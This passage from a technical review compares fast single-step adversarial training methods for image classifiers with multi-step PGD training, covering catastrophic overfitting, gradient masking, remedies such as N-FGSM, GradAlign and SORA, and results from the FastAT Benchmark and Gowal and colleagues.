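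| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

At m = 8, free training took about a seventh of the time of PGD training and gave one percentage point more robust accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it did better on both measures, with 62.1% clean and 25.9% robust accuracy, compared with 59.9% and 22.8% for seven-step PGD training. Free training also made adversarial training on ImageNet possible for a small laboratory. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet model in two days on four graphics processors, whereas earlier groups had used 53 and 128.

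However, training repeatedly on the same batch may make the network forget earlier images, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To isolate the effect, Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in training without any attack. Clean accuracy fell slightly when the number of repeats, m, was small and sharply when it was large, but at m = 16 it was still higher than that of the PGD-trained models. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes avoiding repeated batches by carrying gradient information from one epoch to the next.

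Gradient reuse doesn't work equally well in every training method. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, became unstable when its developers simply added gradient reuse. They suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because the attack used running averages while the weight updates used the current batch's statistics.

"Free" adversarial training is called free by comparison with a long ordinary training run. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that Shafahi and colleagues needed more than ten hours to train on CIFAR-10 with this method, while ordinary training can take minutes.

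Pan and Yao's benchmark is less favourable to free training. Under AutoAttack, free training reached a robust accuracy of 44.3% in 1,979 seconds, while PGD training took 6,954 seconds to reach the same figure. But PGD training reached 50.5% in 7,027 seconds when they added weight averaging, which means testing the model with a running average of its weights from training. They write that they used weight averaging for every method, so the 50.5% result is probably the fairer comparison. Compared with that result, free training took 72% less time but lost about six percentage points of robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 75.2% against 82.4%.

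## How single-step training collapses, and what prevents it

FGSM training needs a quarter as many gradient passes as seven-step PGD training, but it can fail without any sign in the training loss. The model then classifies most FGSM examples correctly and almost every PGD example wrongly. Researchers noticed milder forms of this problem several years before they identified the sudden collapse.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

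Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported an early sign of this collapse in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained an Inception v3 network on batches that mixed clean ImageNet images with single-step adversarial examples. The network then classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, even though the perturbations are meant to make images harder to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In a two-class linear model with weights w, for instance, FGSM adds −ε·sign(w) to every image of one class and ε·sign(w) to every image of the other. A deep network can learn to infer the label from such patterns. They therefore recommended computing the gradient for the model's predicted class or its least likely class instead. Multi-step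 attacks didn't leak labels, probably because their perturbations are less predictable. Training on single-step examples gave little protection against multi-step attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues described a more general problem called gradient masking. A network can lower its loss on single-step examples without becoming robust, by changing its gradients so that a single step finds only weak perturbations. The researchers found evidence of this in ImageNet networks trained on single-step examples, which made more errors on examples from other networks than on single-step examples computed on their own gradients, the reverse of the usual pattern. The single-step attack fooled these networks much more often when it began with a small random step.

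Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds examples made on other, already trained networks. The weights of those networks stay fixed, so the new network can't weaken these examples by changing its own gradients. The method requires extra networks, and it mainly improved robustness to transferred examples, while multi-step attacks with full access to the model still worked.

### The random start and catastrophic overfitting

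Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a random start could make FGSM training nearly as effective as PGD training. The resulting attack is a single PGD step of size 1.25ε. With a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, they reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, they reached 43% in 12 hours, while free adversarial training had needed about 50 hours.

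Longer CIFAR-10 runs gave the following results at ε = 8/255, with the same speed-ups for every method and a 50-step PGD attack as the test:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85% | 0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 84% | 46% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86% | 0% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82% | 51% | 69 |

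Wong and colleagues called the collapse of single-step training catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rose. They suggested measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping as soon as it drops.

The failure with a step of 16/255, or 2ε, helps explain what the random start does. A step that large takes every entry to the edge of the budget, wherever it started, so the perturbation is as long as in plain FGSM. With a step of 1.25ε, about three entries in eight stop short of the edge, so the perturbation is shorter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, and that randomness in itself matters little. They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so the collapse doesn't require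 a deep network.

The random start is not enough to prevent collapse at larger perturbation budgets. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs with a random start on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, all of which collapsed. The final model had 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD.

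### How the loss surface bends

Early in training, the loss rises almost linearly from the image to its FGSM example, and FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations. The weight update lowers the loss at the FGSM example, but the objective doesn't constrain the loss at points between the image and that example. The network can therefore reduce its training loss by learning a curved loss surface, where the loss rises at smaller perturbations within the budget and falls again at the FGSM example.

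Suppose t measures the distance along the FGSM direction, with t = 0 at the clean image and t = 1 at the full budget. The loss is 0.5 + t before the surface bends and 0.5 + 6t(1 − t) afterwards:

| Distance t | Loss before bending | Loss after bending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

After the bend, the gradient at the clean image still points towards t = 1. FGSM now steps over the peak, so the training loss has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5. PGD with steps of 0.25 stops at the peak, where the worst-case loss has risen to 2.0. With two classes, the model now classifies both the clean image and the FGSM example correctly but misclassifies the point halfway between them. Further FGSM training can't correct this because it never samples the peak. The FGSM examples have become about as easy as clean images,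 and the network can improve its clean accuracy at the expense of robustness.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a real network after the collapse. When they tested the network with FGSM perturbations of several sizes, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, a perturbation three times as large. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the model performs well only at certain perturbation sizes.

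Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in more detail by saving the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. Finer measurements showed that this cosine declined over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, so the FGSM attack had begun to fail before PGD accuracy collapsed.

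Even a multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse if it is too weak. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD showed that the model had lost its robustness. This was gradient masking, and to anyone using only the three-step test, the model would have seemed to improve.

Pan also found that the images lost their robustness at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The first to fail were those where the correct class had the smallest lead over the other classes. The images failed in partly the same order in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

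The collapse also occurs in newer architectures. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, an attention-based image network, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using FGSM with a random start and a budget of 4/255. Robustness to PGD began to collapse after epoch 43. At epoch 57 the model was 52% accurate under FGSM but only 9.78% accurate under 100-step PGD.

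### Noise and smoothness penalties

*Make Some Noise* (Pau de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which uses a wider random start. Each entry of the perturbation starts between −2ε and 2ε and then moves by ε, and N-FGSM doesn't clip the result to the budget. It takes no more gradient passes than FGSM with the ordinary random start.

Perturbation length alone doesn't easily explain why N-FGSM works. Its typical perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM's, and an entry can end as far as 3ε from its original value, yet it prevents the collapse at budgets where plain FGSM fails. Varying the distance seems to help too, since training then samples points where FGSM would otherwise leave a peak in the loss. At larger budgets, N-FGSM does not always prevent the collapse. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained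 five CIFAR-10 networks with N-FGSM at ε = 16/255 and measured an average AutoAttack accuracy of 7.1%, with a confidence interval of more than 11 points either way, evidently because only some of the runs had collapsed.

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises bending directly. It adds a term to the training loss that compares the input gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

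1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

The term is zero if both gradients point the same way and two if they point in opposite directions. In the example above, a random point drawn at t = 0.75 would receive the maximum penalty, because the slope after bending is −3 there and 6 at the clean image.

GradAlign's penalty requires much more computation, because the trainer must differentiate the input gradients again with respect to the weights. De Jorge and colleagues reported that N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness and trained about three times as fast. GradAlign may also be unreliable at large perturbations. Its developers reported that it prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at perturbation sizes up to 16/255, but Zhao and colleagues saw it fail in all three runs at 16/255. Differences in the training schedule or the penalty's weight could explain the disagreement.

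The ELLE penalty (Rocamora and colleagues, 2024) takes less computation and uses only loss values. It draws two random points within the budget and compares the loss at a point between them with the value a straight line would predict. In the example, the losses at t = 0 and t = 1 are both 0.5, so a straight line predicts 0.5 at the midpoint. The actual loss there is 2.0, which gives a squared error of 2.25. ELLE avoids differentiating through a gradient, but it still evaluates extra points, and Teymourian and colleagues found that it used substantially more time or memory than the fastest methods.

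Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on clean images, without an attack, and penalised the size of the input gradient. Their Swin Transformer reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for three-step PGD training, and each batch took 63% as long. The method didn't suffer the collapse they saw with FGSM, but it depends on smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLU units gained hardly any robustness and lost much of its clean accuracy, while the same network with smooth GELU units did nearly as well as with PGD training.

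Another remedy penalises perturbations that lower the loss instead of raising it. An FGSM step normally raises the loss nearly every time, but it can lower the loss when the model's decision boundary is distorted. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) calls the result an abnormal adversarial example. Training on such examples distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin's method, AAER, adds a term that discourages the network from producing them. It needs little extra computation because FGSM training already runs the network before and after the step, so AAER can compare the two outputs.

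### Losses from certified training

Certified training aims to produce a network whose robustness can be proved mathematically. De Palma and colleagues used its methods to stop the collapse under ordinary attacks. Their main tool was interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates a range for each layer's outputs.

For the two-pixel model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 at (1, 1), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 keeps f between 1.6 and 2.4 if we ignore the limits on pixel brightness. Both ends are positive, so no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class. In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer and usually become too wide to prove anything. A loss computed from the worst end of each range therefore overestimates the true worst-case loss, whereas an attack underestimates it.

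De Palma and colleagues combined the two losses in a product they call Exp-IBP:

L_attack^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

The product keeps a huge IBP loss from dominating. If the attack loss is 1, the IBP loss is 1,000,000 and α is 0.1, the product is about 4, while a weighted average would be about 100,000. Networks with narrow IBP ranges can't be strongly nonlinear within the perturbation budget, which would explain why the combined loss prevents the collapse.

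The IBP loss takes about two extra forward runs per batch. De Palma and colleagues designed ForwAbs to reduce this to one, through a copy of the network that uses the absolute values of the weights. ForwAbs adds up the widths of the output ranges as if every unit passed its input through unchanged. On the two-pixel model, this width is 2 × 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.8.

They tested both methods on a seven-layer convolutional network at the very large budget of 24/255. The table shows average AutoAttack accuracy over five runs:

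| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| IBP alone | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 15.1% | 6.2% |

On CIFAR-10, IBP alone, which uses no attack, did best. On CIFAR-100, all the IBP-based methods did worse than five-step PGD. The penalties also reduced clean accuracy considerably when De Palma and colleagues tuned them for robustness. In a deeper network, penalties tuned for 24/255 reduced robustness at smaller budgets, where N-FGSM often didn't need them. The penalties are therefore most useful at budgets where single-step training would otherwise collapse.

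### Second-order step sizes

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, changes the length of the attack step when the surface starts to bend. It compares the input gradient g before the step with the gradient g′ after it. If p = sign(g), the ratio

v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

is 1 when the slope in the attack direction hasn't changed, and it falls as the surface curves downwards. For a quadratic loss, dividing the length of the trial step by 1 − v gives the distance to the peak. In the example above, the slope is 6 at the clean image and −6 after a step of length 1, so v is −1 and the peak is at 1/2, where the table has its highest loss.

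During training, SORA limits the step to 0.02/(1 − v), with a ceiling of 2ε. A ratio v of 0.5 allows steps of up to about 10/255, and a ratio of −1 allows only about 2.5/255. SORA then draws a separate step length between zero and this limit for each pixel value, which also varies the perturbations.

The calculation takes almost no extra time, because training already computes g for the attack, and g′ comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, as in free adversarial training. SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches to set the next step. This assumes that the curvature changes slowly and is similar across batches.

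Teymourian and colleagues also track the cosine between g and g′, which they call PertAlign, as a warning signal. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time, so PertAlign gave no earlier warning in that run, but it took less computation.

They tested a ResNet-18 variant at ε = 8/255 on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images of tissue, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

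| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest permitted step, while on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the length. Removing the adaptive step there reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. The competing methods used the best settings from earlier papers, which their developers had not chosen for medical images. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

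### Weight drift, backdoors and shortcuts

In all the accounts published in 2026, the collapsed model still resists the training attack but not stronger ones. The accounts differ on what causes the collapse. According to the loss-surface account, bending the loss surface lowers the training loss. Pan argues instead that the loss barely changes in the direction of the collapse, so the weights drift that way and nothing pulls them back.

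To test this, Pan compared the current weights with their running average, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. He moved in small steps from the average to the current weights and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this path, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level.

This is good evidence that the loss is much less sensitive than robustness to movement in that direction, but it doesn't show that the loss is neutral. Pan's protocol trains on softened labels, which give the true class about 60% of the target probability. The lowest possible loss is therefore roughly 1.5, and random guessing among ten classes gives 2.3, so a change of 7.5% covers more than a tenth of the range between them. The path also starts from averaged weights rather than the current weights just before the collapse.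 Averaging can itself lower the loss and so hide a reduction that came from the collapse.

To recover from collapse, Pan then added a rule to a single-step method that keeps the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images close together. The rule resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.5% AutoAttack accuracy and took 1.05 hours each, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest fast methods and about two for PGD training. Pan notes that with only four successful runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a ten-point threshold triggered it an epoch later, and final accuracy was only 7.9%.

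In plain FGSM training, the resets did not stop the average from eventually collapsing as well. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, but we would also expect such a bias if minimising the training loss pushed the model towards the collapsed state. Plain FGSM collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of Pan's runs, which suggests a steady push more than random drift. Random drift is more plausible for his improved method, which collapsed in only half its runs.

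Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a particular pattern in its input. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern for each class, and the network learns to recognise the class from that pattern through a separate internal pathway. The idea resembles label leaking, but it is also meant to explain the loss of robustness. Lin similarly proposes that the network forms "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that help it resist the training attack without making it robust in general. Lin's remedy disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training.

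To look for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and added a term that pushed new perturbations away from it. With this term, training with a random start at ε = 16/255 ended with 34% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of zero. This fits the backdoor account, but the term may also have helped simply by making the perturbations more varied, as the noise in N-FGSM does.

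Other results fit poorly with the idea of a trigger. In the collapsed model, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, whereas clear triggers should keep them apart. Zhao and colleagues respond that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of the perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less similar under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform.

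While searching for the hidden pathway, they found that collapsed networks contained a few weights much larger than the average in their layer. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable at 16/255. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not, and clipping the large weights was unreliable. The outlier penalty seems to need little computation, since it added only 0.1 minutes to a 15.4-minute run in a related test without adversarial training. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch also restored stable training, but the collapse tended to return, which also suggests that single-step training pushes the weights towards collapse.

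A sharper test of weight drift would measure the FGSM loss, using ordinary labels, along the path between the current weights just before and just after the collapse. If the loss fell steadily along that path, minimising it would favour collapse; if it stayed flat, drift would be the better explanation. To test the backdoor account, researchers could take one class's average perturbation from a collapsed model and add it to images of other classes. If the perturbation is a true trigger, the model should choose that class much more often than when the perturbation's entries are shuffled.

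## Robustness after training with one gradient step or many

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, and attacked each network with both FGSM and PGD. The networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM. They also became more robust to PGD when the perturbation limit was small, where the loss is close to linear, but not on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

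PGD training worked at the larger budgets too. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network with 99.2% clean accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM. The PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and held up much better:

| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Gradient passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
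| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 random starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 random starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An attack with 50 times as many passes as the 40-step attack used in training lowered accuracy by only four points. The robustness also held when the attack used a different loss from the cross-entropy used in training. Under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, accuracy was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, the latter close to the 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

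PGD training also needed larger networks. The smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters. Small networks like this one performed poorly after PGD training, even when they learned to classify clean images well. Mądry and colleagues took label leaking as a sign that the network is too small. That explanation now looks incomplete, because single-step training also collapses in Wide ResNets and in a Swin Transformer.

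### The FastAT Benchmark

Single-step training has improved a great deal since 2017. The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in April 2026, is the most controlled comparison of the newer methods with PGD. They reimplemented 21 training methods in one codebase and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images. The Tiny-ImageNet results cover 20 methods. Every method used a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a closely related network on Tiny-ImageNet. Training lasted 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and softened labels, and no extra data. Each result averages three runs with different random seeds.

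The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs, for ten of the methods. Four of them have not appeared earlier in this report. FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty that keeps the loss from changing suddenly during training. FGSM-PGI reuses stored perturbations as starting points. LIET removes label information from the training process. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, measured over a whole batch.

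| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 5,612 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 1,824 |
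| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 2,647 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. This holds against PGD without weight averaging, which 14 of the 18 single-step methods beat on CIFAR-10 (excluding free adversarial training). But the single-step methods used weight averaging, which probably explains their advantage as much as the attack does.

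No single-step method beat PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. NuAT came closest on CIFAR-10, 0.39 points behind, which is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. LIET was 0.26 points behind on CIFAR-100, about twice the standard error. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was 0.11 points ahead, but the standard error was also about 0.11, so the lead could easily be chance. LIET was also the best of 17 single-step methods on that dataset, and the top score in a large group is usually partly due to luck.

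The single-step methods also lose some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET classified 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.6% for averaged PGD, a much larger difference than in robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 44.8% and averaged PGD scored 48.1%. FGSM-PGI is the better compromise on CIFAR-100, where it was about one point behind averaged PGD in clean accuracy and 0.6 points behind in robustness.

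Single-step training can still save a lot of time. LIET took 37% as long as averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40% as long on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-RS-CS took 26% as long on CIFAR-10 and lost less than two points of robust accuracy. GradAlign is also a single-step method, but it took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet (35,944 seconds against 28,573). FGSM-PGI is fast but has to store a perturbation for each image, and used 18.6 GB of graphics memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for averaged PGD.

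A method that is robust on one dataset can also do poorly on another. NuAT was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10 but the least robust of all the methods on the other two datasets. Teymourian and colleagues complain that several fast methods need retuning for each dataset and network, and NuAT may be one of them. Averaged PGD was more consistent, ranking first on two datasets and second on the third.

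### How checkpoint selection hides a collapse

Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), measured accuracy on them under ten-step PGD during training, and kept the weights with the highest score. This is sensible, but the benchmark therefore does not measure how robust the network was at the end of training.

Plain FGSM collapsed in every run of Pan's separate experiments on weight drift. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark is still 37.28%, probably because the selected weights date from before a collapse. The clean accuracy of only 69.2% fits this explanation, since a network that stops improving early in the 100-epoch schedule is not fully trained. Keeping the final weights after all 100 epochs might give a model with almost no robustness. The training time of 1,996 seconds covers the whole run, including epochs after any collapse.

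Selection also works badly if the network has learned to resist the attack used for selection but not stronger attacks. Networks trained with the ELLE penalty averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that AutoAttack average and spread. By the same reasoning, the failed run would have kept about 37% under 50-step PGD, so a PGD check would have missed most of the failure. The averages under the two tests differed by 13 points for SSAT, another single-step method, and by less than four points for averaged PGD.

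Checking for collapse after every epoch would add only about a tenth to the training time. Ten-step PGD on 1,000 images needs 10,000 gradient passes, while an epoch of FGSM training on the other 49,000 needs 98,000. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred images at the end of training would catch the cases that PGD misses.

### A second comparison, with a stronger PGD baseline

You and Lee also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and kept the best checkpoint, but with a different learning-rate schedule that dropped sharply at epochs 70 and 85. Their PGD model reached 48.3% under AutoAttack, four points higher than the unaveraged PGD model in the FastAT Benchmark. Some single-step methods therefore beat PGD in the benchmark because its PGD baseline was weak.

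| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 43.3% | 0.86 |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 45.2% | 0.58 |
| NuAT | 83.0% | 47.7% | 1.36 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.5% | 48.4% | 0.89 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.5% | 48.3% | 2.34 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 82.1% | 50.2% | 3.50 |

Here too, the best single-step method, FGSM-PGI, roughly matched ten-step PGD on both measures, and it took 38% of the time. The results don't include the spread between runs, so small differences mean little.

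TRADES, in the last row, is a multi-step method whose training loss adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty on how far the network's output probabilities move under attack. The best single-step methods also go beyond the basic recipe, for example with NuAT's penalty on output differences, so plain PGD may not be the fairest multi-step method to compare them with. TRADES scored almost two points higher than all of them, but the FastAT Benchmark doesn't include it.

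You and Lee measured the effect of the training loss separately, by changing the loss and leaving the attack alone. Let z be the logits for the clean image, z′ the logits for the perturbed image, and L the cross-entropy. Their loss is

L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²

This is always at least as large as the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. In the two-pixel model from earlier, FGSM with ε = 0.75 moves f from 2 to −1. If the two logits are equal and opposite, they change from (1, −1) to (−0.5, 0.5). The three terms are 0.13, 0.36 and 1.13. They add up to 1.61, while the cross-entropy on the perturbed image is 1.31. The last term penalises any large change in the logits, even one that doesn't raise the loss.

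With this loss, N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.2% to 47.0%, and its training time rose from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. Ten-step PGD rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. FGSM-PGI hardly changed, and FGSM with a random start fell to 38.5%. You and Lee suspect that the poor adversarial examples from random-start FGSM made the network smooth in the wrong places. For N-FGSM, the new loss closed more than half of the gap to ten-step PGD trained without it, and added no attack steps.

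### How many steps are worth taking

The methods above differ in several ways, but Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, isolated the number of attack steps better than most studies. They trained a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with and without 500,000 additional images. They trained two models for each setting, kept the one that did better on validation images, and tested it with a combination of attacks slightly stronger than AutoAttack.

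| Attack steps in training | Passes per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.8% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 9 | 86.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 11 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 16 | 17 | 85.9% | 51.3% | 58.9% |

The second step brought by far the largest improvement, 14 points without the extra images. Going from 10 steps to 16 added half a point and needed 55% more passes. Ten repeated runs of the ten-step setting varied by 0.23 points, so the half-point gain is not certain.

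The single-step figure is low, since N-FGSM, also a single-step method, reached 47.8% in the FastAT Benchmark with a smaller network. Gowal and colleagues used FGSM with a random start and a step of 1.25ε, which often collapses in long runs, and they trained for 200 epochs. They also kept the best checkpoint, and its clean accuracy of 70%, close to that of plain FGSM in the benchmark, suggests that it came early, before a collapse. The jump from one step to two may therefore come mostly from avoiding collapse.

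The later rows also mix two effects, the number of steps and the total distance they can cover. With up to four steps, the step sizes add up to 1.25ε, so a pixel value that starts at one edge of the budget can't reach the other. The total is about 1.8ε with eight steps and about 3.6ε with sixteen. Robust accuracy without extra images hardly changed between two and four steps, where the total distance stayed the same. It rose by two points between four and eight steps, where the distance also grew. A four-step attack with longer steps might have produced part of that gain, but Gowal and colleagues did not test one.

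The number of gradient steps matters more at larger perturbation budgets, where the loss is more curved. In CIFAR-10 experiments by De Palma and colleagues, at three times the usual budget, ten-step PGD training beat five-step PGD training by 3.6 points.

Some of the computation for extra attack steps might be saved or put to better use. Gowal and colleagues trained with a budget of 9.6/255, still tested at 8/255, and gained one point over the ten-step baseline. That is twice the gain from six more attack steps, and it needs no extra passes. Doubling the training run from 200 to 400 epochs, by contrast, lowered robust accuracy from 50.8% to 50.2%. This is an effect called robust overfitting, in which a network goes on fitting the attacked training images while its robustness on new images declines.

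### Which loss the attack should maximise

An attack step can follow the gradient of different losses. Gowal and colleagues compared three, each in ordinary adversarial training and in TRADES. The first was cross-entropy. The second was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores the true label and measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those on the clean image. The third was the logit difference, which Carlini and Wagner found best for their attack. The table shows robust accuracy for models trained without extra images.

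| Loss maximised by the attack | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50.80% | 52.76% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 48.53% | 51.91% |
| Logit difference | 48.79% | 51.28% |

A loss that helps an attack find adversarial examples isn't necessarily better for training. In ordinary adversarial training, the logit difference gave the highest accuracy of the three losses, 54.7%, under a 40-step PGD attack that used the same loss. Under the stronger set of attacks, its accuracy fell by six points and its apparent advantage became a two-point deficit. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking. With the extra images, the drop was slightly larger, from 61.5% to 55.2%. TRADES reduced the problem but did not remove it.

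Multi-step training can also produce a network that looks more robust than it is, although the damage is far smaller than in a collapse. The choice of loss made a difference of about two points here, roughly the same as going from four attack steps to eight.

### Data and model size

Extra training images raised robust accuracy more than any change to the attack beyond the second step. The table lists the effects of single changes to Gowal and colleagues' ten-step baseline, which had a robust accuracy of 50.8%.

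| Change | Effect on robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 4 attack steps instead of 10 | −2.9 |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | +0.5 |
| TRADES loss | +1.1 |
| Weight averaging | +1.4 |
| Network with 186 million parameters instead of 36 million | +2.1 |
| 500,000 extra images | +7.6 |

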